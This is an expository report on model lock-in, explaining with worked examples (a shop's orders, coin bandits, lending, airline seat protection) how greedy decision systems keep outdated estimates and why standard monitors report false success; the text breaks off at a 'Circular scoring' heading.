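# Model lock-in: how an obsolete model persists when a decision system stops testing it

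## What model lock-in is, with a worked example

Model lock-in occurs when a decision system keeps an outdated estimate because the policy based on that estimate produces no data that would correct it. The problem arises when a system can learn what an action yields only by taking that action. A retailer that has stopped placing large orders collects no new sales figures for large orders, so if its customers start to want more, its records will show little sign of the change. Researchers have studied this problem in control theory, game theory, the economics of pricing and stock, and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the payoffs of its own actions. These fields use different terms, so a small example will help define them.

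### The shop

A shop places either a small or a large order every morning. The small order always sells out and earns 10. When the shop last studied its sales, a large order earned 8. Demand has grown since, and the payoff of a large order has risen by 0.02 a day, so that on day *t* after the study it would earn

8 + 0.02*t*

which comes to 10 on day 100 and 15.3 on day 365. The shop does not know this. It still works with 10 and 8.

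Those two numbers are the shop's *model*, its current estimates of what each available action would yield. Its *policy* is the rule that assigns an action to each situation. Every morning at this shop is alike, so the rule is just "order small". A *greedy policy* always takes the action with the highest estimated yield under the current model. Control theorists call this certainty-equivalence control. *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control* (Keskin and Zeevi, 2017) describes a decision maker who updates an estimate after every observation and uses it to choose the next action. The method is the baseline for every problem in the reinforcement-learning chapter of the machine-learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), and it is typically competitive. On the day of the study, ordering small was the shop's best choice.

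The *on-policy data* are the recorded results of the actions the current policy takes, here a long list of tens. The large order is an *untried action* because the policy never takes it, so the record gains no new results for it. *Drift* is a change in what actions yield after the shop has fitted its model. The shop's drift starts on day 1 but does no harm at first. From day 101 it is a *hidden drift*, which is a drift that makes an untried action the best one.

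Most of these terms follow Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026), who use a very similar retailer as their illustration in *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator*. They point out that if a store keeps its old order and sells out, the retailer learns that everything on the shelf sold, but not whether a larger order would also have sold.

What does this cost the shop? *Regret* is the payoff lost against a stated better policy over the same period. Take as the better policy a rival shop that switches to the large order on day 100. Up to that day the two earn the same. On day 101 the rival is ahead by 0.02, on day 102 by 0.04, and on day 365 by 5.30. Over the year the differences add up to

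0.02 × (1 + 2 + … + 265) = 0.02 × (265 × 266) / 2 = 704.9

so the shop has lost about 705. It earned 365 × 10 = 3,650 and the rival about 4,355. The word "stated" in the definition matters: against a shop that ordered large from the first day, the regret is only about 606, because that shop would have lost 99 before demand caught up with it.

| Day | Small order earns | Large order would earn | Model's estimate for the large order | Lost so far against the rival |
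|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8.02 | 8 | 0 |
| 100 | 10 | 10.00 | 8 | 0 |
| 200 | 10 | 12.00 | 8 | 101 |
| 300 | 10 | 14.00 | 8 | 402 |
| 365 | 10 | 15.30 | 8 | 705 |

The loss grows roughly with the square of the time since day 100. After *n* days it is 0.01 × *n*(*n* + 1), so a second year on the same trend would raise it from 705 to about 3,975. Parikh and colleagues prove a similar result, in which regret grows with the square of the time the system runs. Their formula gives about 354 for the shop's numbers, rather than 705, because in their example the untried action improves only in periods when the system takes the old one. A rival who switches therefore stops the improvement, and does best to wait until halfway between the crossing and the end. In the shop's case, the number of customers grows regardless of what the shop orders, so its rival can switch at once and keep all the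 later growth.

### Round the loop

On day 200, the shop estimates that a small order will earn 10 and a large order 8, so it orders small. It sells out by evening and records that the small order earned 10. When the shop refits its model overnight, the average for small orders is still 10. The estimate for large orders stays at 8 because the shop has no new data on them, even though a large order that day would have earned 12. The shop therefore starts day 201 with the same two estimates.

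The frequency of refitting plays no part in this. A standard way to refit blends the old estimate with the new results:

new estimate = (*w* × 8 + *S*) / (*w* + *N*)

Here *N* is the number of large orders since the study, *S* is what they earned in total, and *w* is the number of observations the old estimate counts for. The shop has placed no large orders, so *N* and *S* are both zero and the formula gives 8 whatever *w* is. Refitting more often, changing how much the shop trusts the old study, or giving recent days more weight makes no difference, because the shop has no new results for the large order. Pooling records from a thousand branches running the same policy wouldn't help either.

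Parikh and colleagues use *lock-in* for this property of a model that estimates each action separately. Here the term is slightly broader and covers any outdated estimate that persists because the policy based on it produces no data that would correct it. Parikh and colleagues also give conditions under which a greedy policy never returns to the untried action. Roughly, some other action has to start out above the untried action's old estimate and keep yielding more than that estimate. The small order always earns 10, which is more than the large order's old estimate of 8, so the shop never switches. If the small order began to earn less than 8 for long enough, the shop would try the large order and find out what it earns, even without deliberate exploration.

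A *departure* is a single use of an action the current model does not recommend. One large order on day 200 would have brought in 12 and added the first new figure to the record. But every day of the year, the shop's model values that order at 8, a loss of 2, and this estimate discourages the shop from placing the order that would test it. The textbook chapter *Exploration and Exploitation* explains that, in general, an agent that always exploits its estimates keeps trying the same action and may miss a better one with a lower current estimate.

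The shop also sees nothing surprising that would prompt a second look. It expects 10 and gets 10, so a check of forecasts against takings would return a *false success*, a report that the policy is working when a better action is available and unseen. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) defines a closely related state in game theory. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player responds as well as possible to what he believes about the others, and those beliefs are correct for everything that actually happens in play. No player sees anything that contradicts his beliefs, but they can be wrong about moves that nobody makes. Similarly, the shop is right about small orders and wrong about large ones.

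The example depends partly on the shop doing the same thing every day, which real systems may not do. A seller with a limited stock to clear each season keeps changing its price as the stock runs down. According to *Learning to bid and bundle* (2026), a paper on online retail, den Boer and Zwart showed in 2015 that a slightly modified greedy pricing policy learns from those changes. The same paper also describes a case like the shop's, in which an advertiser stops learning about clicks once its plan sets its bid to zero, because it then gets no clicks to learn from.

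The other feature is that the shop estimates each order size only from that size's own results. Parikh and colleagues say that lock-in, as they use the term, is a property of the fitted model, not of the data. An analyst with a structural demand model, which derives sales at any order size from assumptions about how customers buy, can sometimes work out the payoff of an order nobody has placed. Suppose the shop's till also recorded when the shelf emptied, and that time moved from late afternoon to noon over the year. With an assumption about how customers arrive through the day, the shop could estimate what a large order would earn. The payoff of the large order might then be *identified*, meaning that the recorded data and the stated assumptions are enough to determine it. If the assumption about arrivals is false, the estimate will be wrong, and the shop will still have no large order on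 record to check it against.

### Failures that resemble it

A model can also be wrong from the start. Suppose the original study was careless and a large order had been worth 12 all along. The loop would preserve the mistaken 8 in the same way, and in a world that does not change, this is what Keskin and Zeevi call incomplete learning. The remedy differs, because a better study would have caught the careless error on the first day but could not have improved on the shop's original 8, which was correct at the time. For this reason, Parikh and colleagues assume that their model fits the historical period exactly, so that any later error comes from the drift. In practice it may be hard to tell which has happened, since both leave the same column of tens.

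A shop can also *correct its model late*. In a reversed version of the example, the large order stays at 8, while the small order starts at 10 and loses 0.02 a day. The small order becomes the worse choice after day 100. If the shop estimates the small order's value by averaging all results since the study, the estimate does not fall below 8 until day 200. The shop then switches, a hundred days late, which ends its loss at 101. The locked-in shop has lost the same amount by day 200, but its loss keeps growing. Refitting helps here too, and the shop would have switched sooner if it had given more weight to recent days.

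The difference is whether acting on a false belief produces evidence against it. Fudenberg and Levine (2008), in *Self confirming equilibrium and Lucas critique*, make the same distinction for economic policy. A policy maker who adopts a mistaken innovation because of a false belief sees the consequences, which are evidence against the belief. But if the belief recommends an action that never generates contradicting data, the policy maker may never correct it, because doing so requires enough experimentation with other actions. Late correction still does harm, and Parikh and colleagues show that when a drift continues, the delay alone can justify a deliberate test.

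The third neighbour, *technological lock-in*, is the one most people will have heard of. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, studied technologies that improve as more people adopt them, and found that chance events early on can commit an economy to a technology that is not necessarily efficient. Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, reproduces a payoff table from Arthur that shows how this can happen. The first adopter gets 10 from technique A and 4 from technique B, so picks A. Each adoption makes A a little better for the next person, while B, with no users, stays at 4. After 90 adoptions A gives 19, but B would have given 31 after the same number of adoptions.

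Railway gauge is Puffert's main illustration. Engineers have usually favoured a broader gauge than the standard 4 feet 8½ inches, which comes from horse-drawn coal carts, but new wheels have to fit the old track and new lines have to connect with their neighbours. Knowing that a broader gauge is better doesn't remove the obstacle, which is the cost of changing or the need for many parties to change together. The shop faces neither, so its lock-in would end the next morning if the owner learned what a large order now earns.

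That test separates the clear cases, but not every case, because ignorance can also help to start a technological lock-in. Puffert stresses that path dependence typically involves imperfect foresight, with adopters settling on a technique before anyone knows how well the alternatives will turn out. He is answering the economists Liebowitz and Margolis, who hold that people who can foresee a better outcome, and can coordinate, will usually find a way to reach it. Switching costs and increasing returns can sustain a technological lock-in after the ignorance has gone, whereas ignorance alone sustains model lock-in.

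### What kinds of evidence can show it

Lock-in is hard to study because a locked-in system does not record the number a researcher most needs, the present payoff of the untried action. Mathematical theory gets around this by making assumptions. It can prove what must happen in every system that meets its conditions, but not that a given shop or hospital meets them. In a computer simulation, the researcher sets the true payoffs and can compute the regret exactly, but the simulated world is only as realistic as the researcher made it. Laboratory experiments also have known payoffs, but they study learners whose decision rule was not programmed, usually over short periods and for small stakes. Only field evidence can show whether lock-in happens in systems people rely on and how much they lose by it. Old records are weak evidence when they contain only on-policy data. Stronger field evidence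 comes from cases where somebody took the untried action, on purpose or by accident, and recorded the result.

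## Theory for a fixed world: how greedy learning settles on a wrong model

A greedy system can stop learning even if the world never changes. It can start with a wrong estimate because of a careless study, like the shop's, or a few unlucky early results. Much of the theory deals with this fixed case, in which each action has one true payoff and researchers can prove whether the estimates reach it.

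### One unlucky toss

Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, posed the problem with two coins. A player has *n* tosses, earns $1 for each head, and does not know the bias of either coin. Before each toss, the player must choose a coin based on the results so far. Statisticians now call this a two-armed bandit, after the slot machine, and call each action an arm.

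Suppose a player earns $1 for each head, and coin A lands heads 80% of the time and coin B 50%. A greedy player tosses each coin once and from then on picks the one with the higher average. If A lands tails and B lands heads, A's average is 0. B's average may fall later, but after one head it can never reach 0, so the player never tosses A again. This start has a 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%, chance of happening, and after it the player earns an average of $300 less over the next thousand tosses than by tossing A. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, give this case as the classic example of greedy failure. A longer trial period makes it rarer. If the player first tosses each coin five times, the chance that A shows five tails and B at least one head is about 1 in 3,200, though the player can also get stuck in other ways.

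Instead of the greedy player, Robbins analysed one who keeps a coin after heads and switches after tails. He showed that this player loses, in the long run, at most about 17 cents a toss compared with someone who knows the better coin. Choosing a coin at random and sticking to it can lose 50 cents. He then gave a rule whose loss per toss shrinks to zero. Before starting, the player reserves some tosses for A and others for B, and plays greedily on the rest. The reserved tosses never run out, but they make up a smaller and smaller share of the total. Both averages therefore converge to their true values, and the loss from the reserved tosses, averaged over all tosses, approaches zero.

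A crowd of customers can also act as a greedy algorithm, if each one reads all the earlier reviews and buys whatever looks best. According to *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026), greedy learning typically has a nonzero probability of failing permanently when results for one arm carry no information about the others.

### When stopping is not a mistake

A greedy player ignores the value of the information a toss might provide. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, considered a seller who accounts for it. The seller does not know the demand at each price, plans optimally over an endless future, and values later profits less than present ones. According to Keskin and Zeevi's summary of the result, even this seller may never identify the best price. Rothschild called this incomplete learning, and Keskin and Zeevi later applied the term to greedy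 policies.

A simplified example shows why stopping can be right. The seller's usual price earns 10 a week. Another price would earn either 12 or 5, and a week's trial would show which. The seller values each week's profit at 90% of the week before, so an extra 2 a week for ever is worth 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20 today. If *q* is the seller's probability that the other price earns 12, the trial is worth

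20*q* − 5(1 − *q*) = 25*q* − 5

and is worth making only if *q* is above 0.2. A seller who puts *q* at 0.15 is right to leave the other price alone. If that probability is accurate, 15% of such sellers give up 2 a week for ever.

The greedy seller stops much sooner. He tries the other price only if he expects it to earn more than 10 this week, which requires *q* to be above 0.71. When *q* is between 0.2 and 0.71, he turns down a trial that would be worth its cost. For a more patient seller, who values each week at 99% of the last, the threshold for a worthwhile trial falls from 0.2 to about 0.024. Real sales are noisy, so a seller can start above the threshold, try the better price, have a few bad weeks and rationally give it up.

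A seller can therefore plan well and still keep a wrong estimate permanently. Regret weights a loss in the thousandth week as heavily as one today, whereas Rothschild's seller gives later losses less weight. Easley and Kiefer (1988) extended Rothschild's finding from a short list of prices to fairly general sets of actions. McLennan (1984) also wrote on incomplete learning.

### Where a wrong estimate can settle

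Not every wrong model can survive. Borkar and Varaiya (1979), in *Adaptive control of Markov chains, I*, studied a system that moves between states with probabilities that depend on the controller's action. The controller has a finite list of candidate models, one of which is true. At each step it picks the model that makes the record so far most likely and applies the policy assigned to that model. Borkar and Varaiya proved that the choice of model eventually settles, and they found a condition that the final model *m* must meet. In the notation of Mete, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning*, slightly simplified, it is

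*m*(*x*, *y*, π(*x*)) = *p*(*x*, *y*, π(*x*)) for all states *x* and *y*

Here π is the policy that goes with *m*, π(*x*) is the action it takes in state *x*, and *p* gives the true probability of moving from *x* to *y* under that action. The condition requires the final model to make the same predictions as the true one for the actions the policy takes, but places no limit on its errors about other actions. The model from the shop's careless study, in which a large order is worth 8 instead of the true 12, would therefore satisfy the condition.

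Mandl showed in 1974 that greedy control finds the true model if any two candidate models make different predictions for every action in every state, because every action then helps to tell them apart. The two coins don't meet this condition, since two models can make the same prediction for B but different predictions for A.

The final model also never overestimates the best available payoff. It is right about what its own policy earns, which is the highest payoff it considers possible, and no policy can earn more than the true best. At the shop, the model's highest payoff is 10 and the true best is 12. The controller discovers that a payoff is overestimated by taking the action, but it avoids actions whose payoffs are underestimated, so those errors can persist. Kumar and Becker (1982) noticed this bias and countered it by adding a bonus for models with a higher best payoff when scoring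 the candidates. The bonus has to grow without limit but more slowly than the evidence. The controller then tests models that predict high payoffs and drops those that fail, and its long-run average payoff reaches the true best. *Optimistic World Models* (Mete, Sheikh and colleagues, 2026) applies the same correction to programs that learn a simulator of their environment and train a policy inside it, because separating those two steps resembles certainty-equivalence control.

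A linear system illustrates the ambiguity. Suppose a room's deviation from its target temperature is *x*, a heater applies an input *u*, and the next deviation is *Ax* + *Bu* plus noise. If the controller always sets *u* = *Kx*, the next deviation is (*A* + *BK*)*x* plus noise, so the controller can learn only the sum *A* + *BK* from its data, not *A* and *B* separately. With *K* = −0.5, the sum is 0.5 both when *A* = 1 and *B* = 1 and when *A* = 0.75 and *B* = 0.5. *Statistical Learning Theory for Control* (2022) explains that systems that match in this way generally have different optimal policies, so the controller needs to add small disturbances to its input to distinguish them.

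The exception is a controller whose only objective is to keep the deviation small, with no penalty for heating. In the one-dimensional case, its best *K* makes *A* + *BK* equal to zero. Any other pair of *A* and *B* that fits the same record also makes this sum zero, so it has the same best *K*. The controller may have the wrong *A* and *B*, but this doesn't make its control any worse.

### A fixed point with no information

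A system that can adjust its action by tiny amounts might seem safer than one choosing between two coins, because it rarely repeats exactly the same action. Keskin and Zeevi show that it can still get stuck. Their decision maker chooses a number *x* each period and observes

*y* = θ*x* + noise

where θ is an unknown sensitivity, such as the effect of price on demand. Each new least-squares estimate of θ sets the next *x* through a fixed rule, which would give the ideal action if the estimate were correct. In their first example the true θ is 2.5, the noise has a standard deviation of 3, and the rule is to set *x* to the estimate minus 1. The ideal action is therefore 1.5.

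An estimate of 1 leads to the action 0, and the response is then pure noise whatever the value of θ. Least squares gives this observation no weight, so the estimate stays at 1 and the next action is 0 again. This makes 1 a fixed point of the cycle of estimating and acting, and Keskin and Zeevi call it the *uninformative estimate*.

An estimate can get stuck near 1 without landing exactly on it. In this model, the information from one observation is proportional to *x*². At the ideal action, *x*² is 2.25, but with an estimate of 1.1 the action is 0.1 and *x*² is 0.01, so the decision maker learns 225 times more slowly. The estimate is then unlikely to move far, and the next action is again close to 0. In 2,000 simulated runs, 20% of the estimates converged to 1 and were still close to it after 30,000 periods.

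Keskin and Zeevi's first theorem covers any rule that moves steadily in one direction as the estimate rises, with a slope that stays within fixed positive limits. For any true θ other than the uninformative value, the estimate has a positive probability of settling on the uninformative value. Only two outcomes are possible. The estimate converges to the truth if the running total of *x*² grows without limit, and to the uninformative value if the total levels off.

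The theorem does not give the size of the probability, and the 20% comes from the numbers used in the example. Some prior knowledge can remove the danger. If the decision maker had known that θ was at least 1.2, the action could never have fallen below 0.2, and another of their results guarantees that the estimate would have converged to the true value.

Keskin and Zeevi's example shows that an action can get stuck even when the permitted range has no edges. In earlier examples, such as one by Lai and Robbins (1982), the action got stuck at the edge of the range, which suggested that the edge was the cause. Keskin and Zeevi's medical illustration shows how an uninformative action might arise in practice. A physician knows the expected response to the standard dose and wants to learn how strongly patients react to a change in dose. The closer the chosen doses are to the standard one, the less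 the results reveal about that reaction.

### Decoys

Slivkins and colleagues identify exactly which problems can trap a greedy learner when it has a finite list of possible payoff tables that includes the true one. Each observed result is the chosen action's true average payoff plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation 1. Starting from some warm-up data, the learner repeatedly finds the table that best fits all the results so far by least squares, then takes the action with the highest payoff in that table.

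Suppose the shop has three tables on its list, with payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Candidate table | Small order | Large order | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (true) | 0.5 | 0.7 | Large |
| B | 0.5 | 0.3 | Small |
| C | 0.8 | 0.6 | Small |

A *decoy* is a table whose best action is not truly the best but pays exactly what the table promises. If *f*\* is the true table with best action *a*\*, and *f*′ is the decoy with best action *a*′, then

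*f*′(*a*′) = *f*\*(*a*′) < *f*\*(*a*\*)

Tables B and C both recommend a small order, which earns the shop 0.5 on average, although a large order would earn 0.7. Table B is a decoy because it correctly predicts 0.5 for the small order. Table C is not a decoy because it predicts 0.8, which enough results averaging 0.5 will rule out.

An inferior action is *self-identifiable* if its true average payoff, together with the list, is enough to prove it inferior. A problem is self-identifiable if all its inferior actions are. At the shop, a payoff of 0.5 for small orders fits both A and B, and the small order is best under B, so that payoff doesn't prove the small order inferior. Slivkins and colleagues show that a problem is self-identifiable exactly when the true table has no decoy on the list. If B were true instead, the inferior action would be the large order, with an average payoff of 0.3.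 No other table on the list gives 0.3 for a large order, so greedy learning would succeed with the same list.

Their theorem covers both cases. Without a decoy, expected regret after *t* rounds is at most

*T*₀ + (*K*/Γ)² × O(log *t*)

where *T*₀ is the number of warm-up rounds, *K* the number of actions, and Γ the smallest non-zero gap between the true table and any other table on any action. The O means "up to a constant factor". Regret of this kind grows very slowly, since log *t* only doubles between round 1,000 and round 1,000,000. The proof rests on the fact that an inferior action can't last. Once the learner has taken it often enough to pin down its payoff, every table that still fits ranks some other action higher.

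With a decoy, and one warm-up result for each action, there is a positive probability *p* that the learner takes the decoy's action in every later round, for ever. Expected regret is then at least

(*t* − *T*₀) × *p* × (*f*\*(*a*\*) − *f*\*(*a*′))

which grows in a straight line.

In the shop example, tables A and B agree about small orders, so only large orders can distinguish them. Their values for large orders are 0.7 and 0.3, so B fits better than A if the one large order in the warm-up returns less than the midpoint, 0.5. The shop then orders small whether it believes B or C, so it never gets another result for a large order. A normal draw with mean 0.7 and standard deviation 1 falls below 0.5 about 42% of the time, so *p* is about 0.42. Expected regret is therefore at least 0.42 × 0.2 = 0.084 a day, or about 31 over a year. With 25 warm-up orders of each size, the chance of getting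 stuck this way falls to 16%, and with 100, to 2.3%.

In other problems *p* may be tiny, as Slivkins and colleagues acknowledge. The general guarantee shrinks exponentially as the number of actions rises or the gaps between tables narrow. Losses that grow in a straight line can also grow slowly. Suppose a seller's profit at price *a* is 0.5 − (*a* − 0.6)², with its peak at 0.6. A curve of the same shape with its peak at 0.5 and a height of 0.49 is a decoy, because a price of 0.5 does earn 0.49. A seller who settles there loses only 0.01 a period, but one who settles on the decoy with its peak at 0.3 and a height of 0.41 loses 0.09.

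Slivkins and colleagues find decoys for almost all problems in several standard families, including those where payoffs are linear or polynomial in the action and those where payoffs change gradually from one action to the next. They also show that greedy learning's success in self-identifiable problems is due mostly to the problems themselves, because any algorithm has slow-growing regret there if it avoids actions that its data have already shown, with high confidence, to be inferior.

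### When greedy learning works

Greedy learning does much better when the situation changes from round to round and a simple formula links the payoffs. The standard model is the *linear contextual bandit*, in which the learner sees a description of the situation, called the context, before it acts. Consider a website that shows each visitor one of several offers. Two numbers describe each pairing of visitor and offer: *u* for how well the offer matches the visitor's past purchases, and *v* for whether accepting it means signing up as a member. The average payoff is

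θ₁*u* + θ₂*v*

with the same unknown θ₁ and θ₂ for every offer.

Suppose the greedy site shows one visitor an offer with *u* = 1 and *v* = 0, and such pairings average 0.3. For another visitor, the highest-ranked offer has *u* = 1 and *v* = 1, and such pairings average 0.8. The site can work out that θ₁ is 0.3 and θ₂ is 0.5, so it can estimate the value of offers it has never shown. It learned this without deliberate experiments, because the change of visitor provided the variation it would otherwise have got by showing an offer it did not rank highest.

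Slivkins and colleagues prove a general version for contexts described by *d* numbers. Suppose each action's possible descriptions vary in all *d* directions, independently of the other actions' descriptions. Then any policy produces enough different cases to give *d* independent equations, which determine all *d* unknowns and rule out any decoy.

The variation can be small. Slivkins and colleagues cite earlier work showing that when random noise of size σ disturbs every description, greedy learning has regret of at most roughly √*T*/σ after *T* rounds. Halving the noise doubles this bound, so a site with nearly identical visitors could still learn, but slowly. Greedy learning can also do well when very many actions are nearly optimal, presumably because wrongly rejecting one good action does little harm if others almost as good remain.

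Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, prove that "greedy sampling" has very slow-growing regret in problems that penalise straying from a reference policy. However, they use "greedy" in a different sense. Their algorithm draws actions at random from a distribution that favours higher estimated payoffs, so it can keep collecting results on actions other than the top-rated one.

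The linear guarantee can fail when the variation doesn't cover a direction that affects which offer is best. Suppose only one of the site's offers, a loyalty card, involves signing up, and its description is always *u* = 0, *v* = 1. The other offers always have *v* = 0, while *u* ranges from −1 to 1. Let the true values be θ₁ = 0.5 and θ₂ = 1, so that the card earns 1 from every visitor and no other offer earns more than 0.5. A model with θ₁ = 0.5 and θ₂ = −1 is a decoy. It predicts the right payoff for every other offer but a loss of 1 for the card, so the site never shows the card. Data from millions of varied visitors would let the site estimate θ₁ very precisely but would provide no information about θ₂. The site would earn at least 0.5 less from each visitor than if it showed the card.

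The simple formula matters as much as the variety. If the site can assume only that similar pairings have similar payoffs, it can learn little about one offer from the results of a very different one. Slivkins and colleagues find that problems of this kind typically have decoys too, even with contexts.

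## Why monitoring can report success after the model has decayed

By day 365 the shop is losing 5.30 a day and has lost about 705 since demand caught up with the large order. Suppose the owner now checks whether her ordering model still works. She has a year of sales records, the original estimates of 10 and 8, and five common monitors.

| Monitor | What it computes | Result on day 365 | What it lacks |
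|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast error | Earnings minus forecast for the order placed | 10 − 10 = 0 | A large order to set against the forecast of 8 |
| Earnings against forecast | The year's earnings and the year's forecast | 3,650 and 3,650 | The 4,355 the rival shop earned |
| Change detector | Average of the last 30 days minus average of the first 30 | 10 − 10 = 0 | Earnings from large orders, which would have risen from 8.02 to 15.30 |
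| Regret according to the model | Highest estimate minus the estimate for the order placed | 10 − 10 = 0 | The true payoff of a large order, for which it uses 8 |
| Old model against refitted model | Change in each estimate | 10 to 10, and 8 to 8 | New large orders to refit on |

All five monitors report no problem, and every calculation is correct. But a shop whose large order really was still worth 8 would get the same five results. However, if the small order had begun to earn less, every monitor except the regret according to the model would have detected it.

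The shop's monitoring reports a false success because it has no results for large orders. Other systems have plenty of data but report false successes for different reasons. Four conditions can produce a false success, which this report calls silence, selection, self-fulfilment and circular scoring. A single system can meet several of them at once.

### Silence

An untried action leaves no results, and Parikh and colleagues prove that no test of the records can then do better than guessing. Their argument can be illustrated with two towns that differ only in what a large order earns, which stays at 8 all year in one town and climbs to 15.30 in the other. Each town has a shop with the same original study and the same ordering rule.

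Both shops order small on day 1. Daily earnings may vary at random, but small orders produce any given result with the same probability in both towns. Any given record is therefore as likely at one shop as at the other when day 2 starts. Both shops choose by the same rule and again order small. The same reasoning applies to each day through day 365.

An alarm is a rule that takes the record and decides whether to go off. Since every record is equally likely in both towns, the alarm must go off equally often in both. Let α be the highest acceptable chance of a false alarm in the unchanged town and ϑ the highest acceptable chance of missing the change in the other. Then

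1 − ϑ ≤ P(alarm, changed town) = P(alarm, unchanged town) ≤ α

and so α + ϑ ≥ 1. An alarm with a false-alarm rate of 5% detects at most 5% of real changes. The owner could do equally well by ignoring the records and sounding an alarm at random in one shop out of twenty.

The theorem covers alarms that watch the data continuously, and a longer record doesn't help. It requires that, for every action the system takes, the results and the next situation depend on hidden and recorded circumstances in the same way in both worlds. Equal average earnings are not enough. If the till recorded when the shelf emptied, the towns' records could differ and the theorem would not apply.

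Some drift detectors look at a system's behaviour instead of its payoffs. Lee and Shim (2025), in *Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures*, compare a reinforcement-learning program's recent sequence of states with its earlier ones. One of their measures counts the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into the other. They report that such measures can distinguish drifted from undrifted environments at various levels of noise. But the measure can only detect a change that alters the states the program visits. The shop's sequence is "sold out" every evening in both towns, so the number of edits is zero.

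### Selection

Many systems do take the action, but only in some cases. A lender has thousands of repayment records, all from people it approved. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) studies how to evaluate predictions using records like these. In machine learning, a "label" is a recorded outcome. The paper's main example is bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant would have failed to appear only if a judge releases him.

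Suppose a lender's model approves 600 of 1,000 applicants and predicts that the other 400 would default. Of the 600, 570 repay, so the model is right about 95% of the applicants whose outcomes the lender can see. Of the 400 declined, 280 would have defaulted, so the model is right about 850 of the 1,000. Then the economy improves, and in the next 1,000 applications only 40 of the 400 declined applicants would have defaulted. If the approved applicants repay as before, the model is now right about 610. Its accuracy across all applicants has fallen from 85% to 61%, but the monitored figure stays at 95% because it includes only approved applicants.

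An analyst could try to estimate the missing outcomes from approved applicants who resemble the declined ones. This is risky when people make the decisions, because they may act on unrecorded information. For example, a judge might detain a defendant because of how he behaves in court. Detained defendants may then be riskier than released defendants with identical files, which would make the released defendants a poor guide to the detained ones.

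Lakkaraju and colleagues get around this by using differences between judges. If the court assigns cases at random, a lenient judge releases many defendants whom a strict judge would have held, and the court records what they do. The analyst takes the defendants the lenient judge released and lets the algorithm detain the riskiest of them until its overall release rate matches the strict judge's. The analyst can then compare the algorithm's failure rate with the strict judge's using only recorded outcomes. The method can't cover defendants whom even the lenient judge detained. It also needs decision makers who differ, so it can't be used in an organisation that applies one automated policy everywhere.

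Stock limits select outcomes too, because recorded sales are the smaller of demand and stock. If a shelf holds 50 items and demand on three days is 40, 50 and 80, the recorded sales are 40, 50 and 50. The monitor can detect a fall in demand below 50 but not a rise above it. Parikh and colleagues simulate a fleet of vending machines with this asymmetry. The operator sees falling demand in the sales data but doesn't see how the larger orders that rising demand would justify would have sold.

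*The Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*, a master's thesis (Eijken, 2009), calls such records "truncated demand". In its example, a traveller finds a fare sold out on an airline's website and leaves, and the airline never records that he wanted a ticket. Statistical methods can correct for truncation by using data from the days when stock did not run out and an assumption about how demand behaves above the limit. If the product sells out every day, the correction depends almost entirely on the assumption.

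### Self-fulfilment

A forecast can also come true because the system acted on it. The best-worked case is the airline spiral-down effect, which Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004), in *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*, describe for a flight with two fares for the same seats. The airline holds back some seats for full-fare customers, and the number it holds back is the protection level. A standard formula, Littlewood's rule, sets it. The airline should hold another seat for as long as the full fare, times the chance of selling the seat at that fare, exceeds the discount fare. If *H*(*x*) is the probability that full-fare demand is at most *x*, the protection level *x* satisfies

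*H*(*x*) = 1 − discount fare / full fare

With fares of $100 and $70, the right-hand side is 0.3, so the airline holds a number of seats that full-fare demand will exceed 70% of the time.

The number of full-fare sales depends on how many discount seats the airline offers, because many customers will pay the full fare if nothing cheaper is left but take the discount when they can get it. The rule, however, treats full-fare demand as a fixed feature of the market.

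In a simplified version, a plane has 100 seats, and the same 90 customers want to fly each week. All of them would pay $100 but prefer to pay $70. The airline starts with a forecast of 100 full-fare customers, and after each flight it uses that flight's full-fare sales as the next forecast. Because the forecast is a single number, the airline follows Littlewood's rule by reserving exactly that many seats for full-fare customers.

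| Flight | Seats held (forecast) | Discount tickets sold | Full-fare tickets sold | Revenue | Forecast too high by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 90 | $9,000 | 10 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 80 | $8,700 | 10 |
| 3 | 80 | 20 | 70 | $8,400 | 10 |
| 4 | 70 | 30 | 60 | $8,100 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 90 | 0 | $6,300 | 10 |
| 11 | 0 | 90 | 0 | $6,300 | 0 |

The first flight has the best possible policy, but its forecast is slightly too high. The airline corrects the forecast to 90, so it releases ten seats at the discount fare. Ten customers who would have paid $100 buy them, and full-fare sales fall to 80. The airline takes this as a drop in demand and releases ten more. On flight 11 the forecast is exactly right for the first time, but revenue is 30% lower than on flight 1, even though all 90 customers would still pay $100.

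A forecast-error monitor would have issued a warning on each of the first ten flights, but following those warnings drove revenue down. The monitor would have reported success once revenue reached its lowest point.

Kleywegt and colleagues simulate a less extreme market with random arrivals and 100 seats. On average, 50 customers who buy only discount tickets arrive first, then 50 flexible customers, then 50 who buy only full-fare tickets. The best protection level is 95. The airline's mistaken model, used once with no updating, recommends 70, a moderate error. When the airline instead keeps updating from recorded sales, the protection level starts at 100 but falls to the worst possible value in the ten runs they show. They add that some practitioners already knew of the effect. The full article, *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt,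 2006), traces the effect to incorrect assumptions about customer behaviour.

Departing from its model once would help this airline less than it would help the shop. If the airline held all 100 seats again on flight 12, it would sell 90 full-fare tickets and then begin the same slide, because its model would still treat customers who switch fares as missing. Unlike the shop, which needs only one new number, the airline needs a model that allows for switching, and even that may not stop the slide completely. Eijken simulated a version of a widely used seat-allocation method that allows for switching, and found that it reduced the spiral without eliminating it. He also warns against treating spiral avoidance as the goal, since a method can avoid a spiral and still earn little.

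### Circular scoring

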